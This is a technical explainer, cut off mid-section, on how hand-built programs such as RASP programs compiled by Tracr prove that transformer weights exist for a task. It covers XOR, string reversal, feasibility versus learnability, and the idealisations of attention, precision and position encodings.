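# Hand-built programs as feasibility proofs for neural networks: what a simulation can and cannot show

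## What does a hand-built program prove about a neural network?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. Training normally sets these numbers by making many small corrections based on examples. A person can also set them by hand, or write a program that uses only operations the network has and translate it into numbers. Researchers mostly do this when trained networks fail at a task and nobody knows whether a network of that kind could do it. A hand-built program that does the task is a feasibility proof because it shows that some setting of the numbers can do it. Most recent feasibility proofs concern the transformer, the type of network inside nearly all large language models.

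*Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (Bruns, 2025) describes such a program for COGS, a benchmark where the task is to output the logical structure of English sentences. The program scored almost perfectly on sentence types where trained transformers had scored near zero, and Bruns concluded that the problem is "learning not capability". The program shows that capability isn't the problem, but it takes more evidence to show that learning is, because other things could also have gone wrong.

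### Architecture, weights and training

The smallest part of a network is a unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and one more number (the bias), and passes the total through a simple non-linear function (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). A threshold unit outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

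A network's architecture is the number of units it has, how they are arranged in layers, and which units feed into which. The weights are the numbers attached to those units and connections, and from here on the term includes the biases. The same architecture computes different functions with different weights.

Training starts from random weights. The network runs on examples with known answers, and a formula called the loss measures how far its outputs are from those answers. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in that direction. After many rounds, training stops, and the weights stay fixed while the network is in use.

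A transformer is a larger network built from the same parts. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the standard version. The input is a string of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, keeping one per position.

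Each layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which let one position read from others. For every position, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It scores position j for position i by multiplying i's query with j's key, entry by entry, and summing the products. The softmax function turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to 1, and position i receives the average of all the values, weighted by those fractions. The fractions change with every input, but the trained weights that produce the queries, keys and values stay fixed. The second part is a small feed-forward network of ReLU units, which works on each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention. Each part adds its result to the vector already at that position.

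An encoder reads its whole input at once. A decoder produces one token, appends it to the input and runs again, and each of its positions can read only from itself and earlier positions.

### Feasibility, learnability, sameness of method

Write f_θ for the function that a given architecture computes with weights θ. Let g be the task, meaning the function that gives the right answer, and let D be a stated set of inputs. Feasibility is the claim that

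there exist weights θ such that f_θ(x) = g(x) for every x in D.

A hand-built program P establishes feasibility in two steps. The first is to show that P gives the right answer, P(x) = g(x), for every x in D. The second is to show that the architecture can reproduce P, meaning that some θ gives f_θ(x) = P(x) for all of those x. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) automates the second step with a compiler that turns a program into weights for a transformer whose output matches the program's on every permitted input, up to numerical approximation. Much of the literature calls feasibility "expressivity" or "expressibility".

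Learnability brings in a training method A and a sample S of examples. The method returns weights A(S), which depend on chance through the random start and the choice of examples. The claim is that

with probability at least 1 − δ, f_A(S)(x) = g(x) for every x in D,

where δ is some small number fixed in advance.

Whether a trained network uses the same method as the program P depends on the network's internal computation. Suppose P computes intermediate values v₁(x), …, v_m(x). The network takes P's steps if there is a translation from the activity of groups of its units to these values that meets two conditions for every x in D. First, the activity of group i translates to v_i(x). Second, overwriting that activity changes the network's output just as the matching change to v_i changes P's output.

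Learnability implies feasibility. If A returns correct weights with any probability above zero, correct weights exist. One successful training run therefore proves feasibility, provided somebody checks the resulting weights on all of D, though it is poor evidence of learnability. If no correct weights exist, no training method will find them, even with more data.

Feasibility does not imply learnability. The definitions suggest this, since feasibility is defined without A or S. For this reason, Papailiopoulos, who maintains a public leaderboard for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers, lists hand-coded and trained models separately. A hand-coded entry counts as a constructive proof "regardless of whether SGD would find it", where SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method. Learnability also depends on the training method. *Training Dynamics of Transformers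 on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) gives evidence that the order in which training adjusts the parts of a transformer can matter, especially for narrow and shallow ones.

Neither of the other claims implies sameness. Sameness does imply feasibility if P is correct, because the trained network is then an example of weights that work. But a feasibility proof remains valid even if the trained network works differently, because the proof shows only that working weights exist.

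Failing to write the program does not show that no weights could implement it. Ruling out feasibility requires an argument that covers every setting of the weights θ.

Proving feasibility on a set of inputs D also proves it on every subset of D, but not on inputs outside D. When D is finite, feasibility can be easy to achieve, because a large enough network can store the answers in a lookup table. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) point this out in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, and therefore ask whether one network of fixed size can handle inputs of every length.

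### XOR with three units

The function XOR, "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Here D has only four members, so a person can check everything. Take three threshold units wired in two layers:

- h₁ fires if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.5
- h₂ fires if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5
- the output fires if h₁ − h₂ exceeds 0.5

In words, h₁ detects at least one 1, h₂ detects two, and the output asks for at least one but not two.

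| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | output | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

That is a complete feasibility proof. The program is the three rules, and the weights are nine numbers: 1, 1 and −0.5 for h₁; 1, 1 and −1.5 for h₂; 1, −1 and −0.5 for the output.

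A single threshold unit cannot compute XOR, a result that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made famous in 1969. Suppose a unit could, firing when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0. It must not fire on (0,0), so b ≤ 0. It must fire on (1,0) and (0,1), so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. It must not fire on (1,1), so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. Subtracting this from the previous inequality gives b > 0, which contradicts the first condition. The lecture notes *The XOR Problem* show the same result geometrically. A single unit fires on one side of a straight line, but the segment joining the two "yes" points crosses the segment joining the two "no" points at (0.5, 0.5), so no line can separate the pairs. The notes also run the classical training rule on a single unit for 100 passes through the data, and the unit makes at least one error in every pass, which no change to the training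 could have prevented.

XOR is an easy case for finding weights by hand. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest studied the same wiring, two hidden threshold units and one output unit, but with n inputs. They proved that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Even for three units, then, failing to find weights by hand is weak evidence that none exist.

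Gradient descent cannot find the XOR weights in a network of threshold units, because a tiny change to a weight almost never changes any output, so the loss gives no direction. It needs units that respond gradually, and whether training succeeds depends on which units are used. *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (2025) reports that two hidden sigmoid units, a smoothed version of threshold units, are enough for training to succeed, though only after many passes. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of the Difficulty in Learning* (2016) finds that a network of this shape can have local minima, which are settings where every small change makes the loss worse although better settings exist elsewhere.

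Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, studied a ReLU network with k units that push the output up and k that push it down, inputs coded as −1 and 1, and no biases. The smallest version that can represent XOR has k = 2. They proved that after training by gradient descent, this version gets at least one input wrong with probability at least 0.75, even though the training set contains all four inputs.

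The 0.75 comes from the random starting weights. The two inputs that need a positive output are exact opposites, (1,1) and (−1,−1), and a ReLU unit without a bias is active on only one of two opposite inputs. Two randomly set "up" units therefore cover both inputs, with at least one unit active on each, half of the time. The same is true of the two "down" units and the other pair of inputs, so all four inputs are covered at the start in only a quarter of runs. Brutzkus and Globerson show that training does not repair a bad start, so the other three quarters fail. With k above 16, some unit of the right kind almost certainly covers each input, and gradient descent succeeds with probability above 0.99. Both networks can represent XOR, since the larger one's spare weights can be set to zero, so the difference is only in whether gradient descent learns it.

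Transformers show the same gap on parity, which extends XOR to longer strings. Shaw and colleagues have a program that computes parity, but *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers can't learn it when the inputs are long enough.

The other two claims can also hold when the methods differ. Another network with three threshold units has h₁ fire if x₁ − x₂ exceeds 0.5, h₂ fire if x₂ − x₁ exceeds 0.5, and the output fire if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 0.5. This network also computes XOR, by testing whether the first input is larger and whether the second is. Its hidden units produce the same pattern for (0,0) and (1,1) but different patterns for (0,1) and (1,0). In the counting network, the patterns are the same for (0,1) and (1,0) but different for (0,0) and (1,1), so no relabelling of the hidden units turns one method into the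 other. Someone who sees only the outputs cannot tell which network produced them.

Examining a network's internal activity may not identify a single program that it runs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR perfectly, then searched it exhaustively. They tested two candidate algorithms against its internal activity, using the kind of interventions described in the definition above, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 different placements altogether. They also found 85 sub-networks that each computed XOR without the rest of the network. Even that definition of sameness, which looks strict, can therefore hold for two incompatible programs at once, so one successful match is not enough to show that a network "does what the program does".

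### Reading a score near zero

Shaw and colleagues begin by asking whether poor benchmark results reflect how people trained the models or a limit of the architecture. Other possible causes include the data and the scoring, and XOR can illustrate all four. A single threshold unit fails at XOR because of its architecture. A three-unit network trained without the example (1,1) may well learn "or" instead, which fits the other three examples, and then the fault is in the data. The small ReLU network had the right architecture and complete data, but its training failed. A sigmoid unit's output always lies strictly between 0 and 1, so a grader who requires exactly 0 or 1 will mark every answer wrong, however clearly the unit separates the cases.

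Results from real experiments are less clear-cut. Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers could not learn to report whether a given edge appears in a graph, which amounts to looking it up in a list. The models learned the task once training gave feedback on every edge, not just on the final answer. On binary addition, accuracy at larger sizes rose with more training data and varied widely between random starts. Both results suggest that the architecture was not the cause of the failures.

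COGS has small examples of the remaining causes. Bruns notes that two words in its test sentences are missing from the main training file by accident, but this affects only about 0.1% of the generalization examples. Scoring probably matters more. COGS compares the output with the expected answer as a string, while a later variant, ReCOGS, accepts any answer with the same meaning, regardless of the order of its parts or the numbering of its words. ReCOGS also drops redundant symbols, and with both changes, trained transformers went from near zero to low but no longer negligible scores.

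A feasibility proof rules out the architecture as a possible cause of a failure, for the inputs and network size it covers, but it doesn't rule out the other three causes. The evidence so far on how much this helps in practice is sobering. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do with the results of actual training. Predictions that a task would be hard held up much better than predictions that it would be easy. One reason they give is that the "easy" predictions tend to rest on handcrafted constructions that training may not find. Predictions that a task will be hard can also be right for the wrong reason. Several theories correctly predicted that transformers would fail at parity, arguing that the architecture could not express it, but the trained networks failed to fit even their own training examples, which suggests that the obstacle was optimization.

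## How does a program become a set of transformer weights?

The XOR proof needed only nine numbers, few enough to choose directly. Even a small transformer has thousands, which are hard to choose one by one and harder to check. Researchers therefore write the program in a language whose operations each correspond to a part of a transformer, which makes translating it into weights routine. The best-known such language is RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers*.

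### The operations of RASP

For an input of n tokens, every sequence in a RASP program has n values, one per position, and every matrix is n × n. The program starts with the sequences `tokens`, which is the input, and `indices`, which holds the position numbers 0 to n − 1. In a transformer, these are the token and position vectors that enter the first layer.

Element-wise operations compute a new value at each position from the values already at that position. For the input "hey", `indices + 1` gives [1, 2, 3]. Arithmetic, comparisons and if-then choices all work this way. The feed-forward part of a layer carries them out, since it also processes each position separately. RASP allows any element-wise function because a large enough feed-forward network can approximate practically any function, but the program doesn't show how large that network has to be.

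`select` determines which positions read from which. It takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison, and returns a matrix of trues and falses. The entry in row i and column j is true if the key at position j and the query at position i satisfy the comparison. For "hey", `select(indices, indices, <)` gives

| | key 0 | key 1 | key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| query 0 | F | F | F |
| query 1 | T | F | F |
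| query 2 | T | T | F |

so each position selects the positions before it. An attention head does the same with its scores, which are high for selected pairs and low for the rest. In both cases, the result for a pair depends only on that one key and that one query.

`aggregate` takes a selection matrix and a sequence of values, and averages the selected values in each row. With the matrix above and the values [1, 2, 3], the result is [0, 1, 1.5], where 0 is the default for a row that selects nothing. If a row selects exactly one position, `aggregate` copies the value there, so it can also move letters between positions. `aggregate` is the averaging step of an attention head, with equal weight on every selected position and none on the others.

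`selector_width` counts the trues in each row. For example, `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` matches each letter with its copies, and its width on "hello" is [1, 1, 2, 2, 1]. Attention can only average, so Weiss and colleagues derive the count from an average. They add a special token at the start of the input, select it in every row, and give it the value 1 and all other positions the value 0. If a row selects w ordinary positions, the average is 1/(w + 1), and an element-wise step inverts this and subtracts 1. For the letter l in "hello", the average is 1/3 and the count is 3 − 1 = 2. Without a start token, the first ordinary position is used instead, and a second head corrects the count if the row already selected that position.

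RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. (ALTA, the later language of Shaw and colleagues, does have loops.)

### Reversing "abc"

The RASP program for reversing a string has three lines:

```
length  = 1 / aggregate(select(1, 1, ==), indicator(indices == 0))
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
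```

The first line finds the length of the input. `select(1, 1, ==)` compares 1 with 1 for every pair of positions, so every position selects every position. The `indicator` function turns true into 1 and false into 0, which gives [1, 0, 0] for "abc". Averaging these values gives 1/3 at every position, and the reciprocal is [3, 3, 3].

The second line works out where each position should read from. In a string of length n, the letter that belongs at position i is the one at position n − 1 − i. For "abc", `length - indices - 1` is [2, 1, 0], and these numbers are the queries. The keys are the position numbers, so row i selects column j when j = n − 1 − i:

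| | query value | key 0 (a) | key 1 (b) | key 2 (c) | `reverse` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| position 0 | 2 | F | F | T | c |
| position 1 | 1 | F | T | F | b |
| position 2 | 0 | T | F | F | a |

The third line copies the selected letter in each row, which gives "cba".

The dependencies between a program's steps determine how many layers it needs. Each `aggregate` needs an attention head in a later layer than the steps that compute its inputs. Each element-wise step goes into the earliest layer where its inputs are ready. For reversal, one head computes the length, the feed-forward part of the same layer computes the query values, and a head in the next layer does the final copying, so the program takes two layers with one head each.

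This count is an upper bound, since a cleverer program might need less. Weiss and colleagues tested how tight such bounds are by training transformers of the predicted size and smaller ones. Transformers trained to reverse strings averaged 99.9% accuracy with two layers, 23.1% with one, and 41.2% with one layer that had two heads. The sorting program also needs two layers, but transformers with one layer learned to sort with 99.0% accuracy. The limited alphabet seems to have let these transformers count each token's occurrences and work out the sorted string from the counts.

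### The same program as weights

To turn the reversal program into weights, first decide what each number in a position's vector stands for. Suppose the alphabet is a, b, c and inputs have at most three letters. Thirteen numbers are enough. Three give the letter in one-hot form, meaning that the entry for the actual letter is 1 and the others are 0. Three more give the position in the same way (p₀, p₁, p₂). One entry, r, holds the average from the first head. Three hold the position to read from (t₀, t₁, t₂), and three hold the output letter. After both layers have run on "abc", the vectors are:

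| | letter | position | r | read from | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| position 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1/3 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| position 1 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 1/3 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| position 2 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 1/3 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |

The network starts with the letter and position entries, and zeros elsewhere.

The first head's query and key weights are all 0, so every score is 0 and softmax gives each of the three positions a weight of 1/3. The value weights copy p₀ into r. Since p₀ is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere, r becomes 1/3 at every position.

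The feed-forward part turns r and the position into the "read from" entries. Take three ReLU units that compute

uᵢ = ReLU(3pᵢ − 6r), for i = 0, 1, 2.

For an input of length 3, r is 1/3, so uᵢ is 3 − 2 = 1 at position i and 0 at the other positions. For length 2, r is 1/2 and uᵢ is 0 everywhere. uᵢ is also 0 everywhere for length 1, so these units respond only to length 3. Connecting u₀ to t₂, u₁ to t₁ and u₂ to t₀, each with weight 1, gives the entries in the table. A few similar units handle lengths 1 and 2.

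The second head does the copying. Its query weights read t₀, t₁ and t₂ and multiply them by a number β, while its key weights copy p₀, p₁ and p₂. Multiplying queries by keys gives a score of β when the query's "read from" position is the key's position, and 0 otherwise:

| | key 0 | key 1 | key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| query 0 | 0 | 0 | β |
| query 1 | 0 | β | 0 |
| query 2 | β | 0 | 0 |

This is the selection matrix with β for true and 0 for false. Softmax gives the selected position a weight of e^β / (e^β + 2), which is 58% for β = 1 and 99.99% for β = 10. The value weights copy the letter entries into the output entries, so with β = 10 the output at position 0 is about 0.00005 for a, 0.00005 for b and 0.9999 for c. Taking the largest gives c. The head has nine non-zero weights, of which three are β and six are 1.

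The small weights on the wrong positions never disappear completely. They do no harm here, but they add up on long inputs.

### Tracr

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does this work automatically. The compiler first turns the RASP program into a graph showing which operations use the results of others. It then lists every value each operation could produce, which is possible because the user fixes the vocabulary and maximum input length in advance, making the list finite. It translates each operation separately, using a library of attention and feed-forward blocks, and assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Finally, it merges the blocks in each layer and writes out the weight matrices.

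Each variable in the program gets its own entries in the vector that passes from layer to layer, as in the reversal example. No other variable uses those entries in any layer, so the variables can't interfere with each other. A categorical variable, such as a letter, takes one entry per possible value. A numerical variable takes one entry, which holds its value.

One of the examples computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are x. For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The network's vectors have 14 entries. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current token is x, and one holds the answer. Keeping these values in separate entries makes the network easy to read but larger than necessary. Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress the vectors to six entries with the same accuracy.

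Tracr must also handle rows that select nothing. RASP allows them, but softmax weights always add up to 1, so a real head has to read from somewhere. Tracr adds a start token to every input and gives it a score of 1/2, while selected positions score 1 and the rest score 0. It then multiplies all scores by 100. If a row selects any positions, the head reads from them because their score of 100 is higher than the start token's 50. If it selects none, the start token has the highest score, and the head reads a harmless default from it.

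Tracr compiles only some RASP programs as written. Keys and queries have to be categorical. A head can copy a categorical value only if it reads from a single position, because the average of two letters is not a letter. RASP also lets programs combine selections with "and", "or" and "not", but Tracr rejects most of these combinations.

"Or" is difficult to implement because a head has only one score for each pair of positions. If the head adds the scores for two conditions, a position that meets both scores 2 and one that meets only one scores 1, though both should count equally as selected. After the multiplication by 100, their scores are 200 and 100, and softmax puts practically all the weight on the first. Lindner and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, no choice of scores avoids this when the two conditions use separate variables.

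A programmer can get around this restriction by combining the variables into pairs before the selection, but this makes the network larger. Pairing a variable that has 20 possible values with one that has 50 takes 1,000 entries. Bruns's program for COGS uses such combinations repeatedly. One of its rules, for instance, selects a following noun phrase if it is either an article with a noun or a proper name. The rule is legal RASP and could be rewritten for Tracr, but the resulting network might be much larger than one would expect from such short code.

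Researchers mostly use compiled networks to test interpretability methods, because they already know how these networks work. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and hard-coded each program as a transformer. Four sort the list first and the other two count duplicates, though any one of the six would have been enough to prove that a transformer can perform this check.

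### From one pass to a decoder loop

RASP, as Weiss and colleagues define it, describes an encoder whose output is as long as its input. But language models are decoders, and the networks trained on COGS also generate their answers with a decoder. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) adapts RASP to decoders by preventing each position from selecting later ones and using only the output at the last position, as the next token.

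RASP has no loops, but the decoder supplies one from outside by running the program again for each new token. One of Zhou and colleagues' tasks is to count from one number to another. Given the prompt "2 5 >", the model should output "2 3 4 5" and then an end token. The program looks up the two numbers and the latest token. If the latest token is ">", it returns the first number. If the latest token equals the second number, it returns the end token. Otherwise it adds 1 to the latest token. These steps fit into a fixed number of layers, however long the count is.

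Reversal also needs a different program in this setting. Position 0 can no longer read the c at position 2, and the length calculation fails too, since each position sees only part of the input. A marker after the input solves both problems. Let s be the position of the marker ">" and m the position of the latest token. The next letter to output is then at position 2s − 1 − m:

| input so far | s | m | 2s − 1 − m | next token |
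|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b c > | 3 | 3 | 2 | c |
| a b c > c | 3 | 4 | 1 | b |
| a b c > c b | 3 | 5 | 0 | a |
| a b c > c b a | 3 | 6 | −1 | end |

One head finds s and a head in the next layer fetches the letter, so two layers are still enough. However, the network now runs four times. In the last run, no position matches −1, and the program turns the default value into the end token.

With the loop, the program P now computes the next token, so the set D that a feasibility proof has to cover must include every partial output that arises, as well as the original inputs. One wrong token is enough to spoil an answer, and it also becomes part of the input for every later run.

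Bruns uses the same loop for an encoder-decoder, a transformer in which one part reads the sentence and another writes the answer. Operations on the sentence can use information from both directions, while those that write the answer can use only what is already there.

With enough runs, a fixed network can carry out very long computations. For example, QwenPU, a processor compiled into the weights of the language model Qwen3.5-4B, can run another, tiny language model as an ordinary program. *LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) estimates that each character of the tiny model's output takes about 25,000 tokens of the large one, so the computation is feasible but hardly practical.

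### Three grades of evidence

Papers that use this route to claim a transformer can do a task offer evidence of varying strength. The weakest kind, which Bruns offers, is a program run in an interpreter. The interpreter follows the definitions of `select` and `aggregate` exactly, using ordinary computer arithmetic with no weights or softmax. Running the program tests whether it gives the right answers. The claim that a transformer can reproduce it then rests on the general argument that every RASP operation has a counterpart in the architecture.

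This mainly leaves the transformer's size unchecked. Weiss and colleagues could determine the number of layers and heads from their programs, but Bruns cannot yet do so for the COGS program. The standard transformers that failed on COGS had two encoder layers and two decoder layers. The program shows that some transformer can do the task, but not that one of that size can. The interpreter's speed doesn't indicate the size either, since a slow RASP program may correspond to a fast network.

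Running a program in an interpreter also tests it only on the inputs that somebody tries. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) translates programs in C-RASP, a variant of RASP based on counting, into a form that existing verification software can handle. The software then tries to prove that a program is correct, instead of running it on examples.

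Compiled weights are stronger evidence because they establish the network's size, and anyone can inspect the number of layers, the number of heads and every weight. The translation may still be wrong, or the target may not be a kind of network that people use. Lindner and colleagues thank a reader for finding a mistake in an earlier draft of their method for combining selections with "and". Tracr's networks also leave out layer normalisation, a step in nearly all modern transformers that rescales each vector. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) adds that Tracr relies on biases in the feed-forward part and on vectors for absolute positions, and that many current models have neither.

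The strongest evidence comes from running the weights through an ordinary forward pass, using the same software and number format that people use for trained models of that type. Sah did this with circuits for six-digit arithmetic, which a compiler added to two existing language models without any training. Normalisation was a serious obstacle because it can change a vector's scale more than 250-fold from one token to another. The circuits therefore store a reference number next to each value. Rescaling multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

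The circuits added to Qwen 3.5 4B solved all 1,200 problems, but those added to Granite 4.2 3B solved only 99.17%. The likely reason is rounding. Both models ran in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and Granite also scored 100% when Sah ran the added circuits in 32-bit arithmetic. Sah's error bounds fit this explanation. The error must stay below one half for a carry to be correct, and the bounds guarantee this for values up to 81 in 32-bit arithmetic but only up to 28 in bfloat16. Neither an interpreter nor the list of weights would have revealed the problem.

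Chawla and Dhiman planned for rounding from the start. The bfloat16 format represents every whole number up to 256 exactly, but it cannot represent 257. They therefore trained a small story generator under constraints that keep its sums within the exact range, then compiled it into 40 layers added to Qwen3.5-0.8B. The compiled generator produced the same characters as a separate whole-number version in every run they tested. The generator was trained rather than hand-built, but the same check works equally well for a hand-built program.

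Running a forward pass is an even more important check when the weights don't come from a trusted compiler. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout, in a single reply and without tools. Three attempts scored 514, 550 and 307 points. A network of the same architecture had scored 25 after conventional training, although better-tuned training can do far better. There was no program to test beforehand, so playing the game was the first real check. Two language models later translated one of the networks into Python, and the code chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

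A successful forward pass does not guarantee correct results on untested inputs, or with the same weights in another number format. It also applies only to the architecture that ran. Sah's version of Granite adds 1,140 entries to the original 2,560 in each position's vector, and Chawla and Dhiman put their 40 layers in front of a 24-layer model. Both results prove feasibility for the enlarged networks, but they don't show whether the original ones could do the same.

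## Which assumptions must hold before the proof applies to a real network?

The reversal network worked despite putting a little weight on the wrong positions because its inputs had at most three letters. The RASP program reverses strings of any length, but a network with the same β would get letters wrong once the strings were long enough. RASP describes an idealised transformer, so a proof that relies on a RASP program applies to a real network only if the idealisations don't affect the result. The ones to check are hard attention, exact arithmetic, position encodings, bounded input length, lookup tables of any size, and computation done outside the network.

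### Hard attention

A hard-attention head reads only from the positions it selects. A real head uses softmax, which never gives a visible position a weight of exactly zero. Suppose one target position has a score β higher than each of the other n − 1 positions. The target's share of the weight is then

e^β / (e^β + n − 1),

and the rest leaks to the other positions. For β = 10, e^β is about 22,026:

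| n | weight on the target | weight on all others together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

How much leakage a network can tolerate depends on how it uses the attention result. The reversal network picks the letter with the largest output. In the worst case, every other position holds the same wrong letter, and the network still picks the right one as long as e^β is larger than n − 1, which is true up to n = 22,027. A head that copies a number has no such step to remove the error, so its result can be far off when 31% of the weight is in the wrong places.

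No single β works for every length, but a large enough β can be chosen if the maximum length n is known. Putting 99% of the weight on the target requires β = ln(99(n − 1)), which is 13.8 for n = 10,000 and 18.4 for n = 1,000,000.

Yang, Strobl and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, ask when one set of weights can imitate hard attention at all input lengths. The obstacle is a lemma Michael Hahn proved in 2020, which covers transformers with ordinary softmax, weights that don't depend on the input length n, bounded position encodings, and other operations that magnify differences by at most a fixed factor. In such a transformer, changing one input token changes any output by at most a constant divided by n. Flipping one bit reverses the right answer to parity, so the outputs for "odd" and "even" have to move closer together as the input grows. Chiang and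 Cholak built such a transformer for parity in 2022. It is correct at every length, but a later component that expects a clean 0 or 1 couldn't use its output.

Every known way round the lemma gives up one of its conditions. Yang, Strobl and colleagues either multiply the scores by a factor that grows with n or let the entries of the position encodings grow. They prove that a factor of n is enough to imitate any network whose heads each read from a single position and get their position information only from masking, which hides the positions before or after the current one. Errors don't pile up from layer to layer, because each head's error stays below 1/4 and two ReLU units then compute

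2·ReLU(x − 1/4) − 2·ReLU(x − 3/4),

which is exactly 0 for any x up to 1/4 and exactly 1 for any x from 3/4 up.

This repair works only for yes-or-no values. In general, hard-attention heads can average several tied positions and pass on arbitrary numbers, and then the factor depends on the gap between the best score and the next best. If the gap shrinks like 1/n², the factor must grow roughly like n² log n, with a constant that grows exponentially with the number of layers.

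Hard attention can also make a network weaker than a real one. Yang, Strobl and colleagues note that masked networks whose heads each attend to a single position recognise exactly the "star-free regular" languages. This fairly small class excludes the task of deciding whether most bits in a string are 1, which a softmax head can do by averaging. So an impossibility result for hard attention doesn't automatically apply to real networks either.

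### Numerical precision

Many constructions assume exact real numbers, while real networks round to 16 or 32 bits. This rounding can break RASP's method of counting, which computes the average 1/(w + 1) and inverts it to get the count w. In bfloat16, 1/190 and 1/191 round to the same number, so a network that stored the average in this format could not distinguish a count of 189 from 190. With 32 bits, the same method could in principle count past ten million.

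Rounding can reduce attention weights to zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over n positions gives each one a weight of 1/n. If the network rounds every number to eight binary places, that weight becomes zero once n exceeds 512, and the head outputs zero. Floating-point formats such as bfloat16 store small numbers much better, but they lose small terms when adding them to a large sum.

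A builder can plan for rounding, as Chawla and Dhiman did, but a construction that doesn't account for it needs an error bound or a test in the number format the real network uses.

### Position encodings and input length

The reversal network had one entry per position, which is simple but makes the vectors as long as the longest input. A more compact method gives position j the key (2j, −j²) and uses the query (i, 1) to read from position i. The score is then

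2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²,

which is highest at j = i and falls with the square of the distance. If the head multiplies these scores by 10, the target gets 0.9999 of the weight at any length, since distant positions contribute practically nothing. The cost is that the numbers get large. Position 17 needs the number 289, which bfloat16 can't represent, and 32-bit numbers run into the same problem at position 4,097. Dividing the scores by n² keeps them small, but then the target's advantage over its neighbours is only 1/n².

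Many current models use a different scheme, RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) gives a construction that uses an irrational rotation angle and is correct under hard attention. No two positions get exactly the same rotation, but on long inputs some get nearly the same one, so with softmax the proof holds only up to a certain length.

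A claim that "transformers can do this task" may refer to one network for all inputs or to a series of ever larger networks, one for each maximum input length N. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built constructions, allows both but asks authors to state how the number of weights grows with N. It also asks that the weights and position encodings be easy to compute, because otherwise the encodings could contain the answer. Suppose someone numbers all computer programs and sets one entry of the encoding for position n to 1 if program n eventually halts. A trivial network could then solve the halting problem, which no computer can solve, by reading this entry at the end of an input of length n.

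### Lookup tables and outside code

RASP permits any element-wise function, however large a feed-forward network it needs. To compute an arbitrary yes-or-no function of m bits exactly, the general method uses one ReLU unit for each input pattern that should give "yes". For the pattern 101, the unit is ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1), which is 1 for that pattern and 0 for the other seven. In the worst case this takes about 2^m units, which is about a million for 20 bits and a trillion for 40. Many functions need far fewer. But if a program first gathers the whole input at one position, a single element-wise function can do the entire task, so even a short program can require an enormous network.

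Ordinary code outside the network always does some of the work. It splits text into tokens, picks the most likely next token and feeds it back. This is harmless as long as the same code would work equally well for any other task. The rules of the leaderboard for ten-digit addition, for example, forbid solving the task in outside code. It is less clear whether a loop may feed back whole vectors of unrounded numbers instead of tokens, since this gives the network much more memory than an ordinary decoder has.

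### C-RASP and its depth theorem

A more limited language, such as the C-RASP that Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024, can address several of these problems at once. A C-RASP program can test which token is at the current position i, combine yes-or-no values, and count the positions up to i where such a value is true. It can also add, subtract and compare counts. C-RASP has no general `select` that matches a query at one position with keys at others, so it can't copy a letter from a computed position as the reversal program does.

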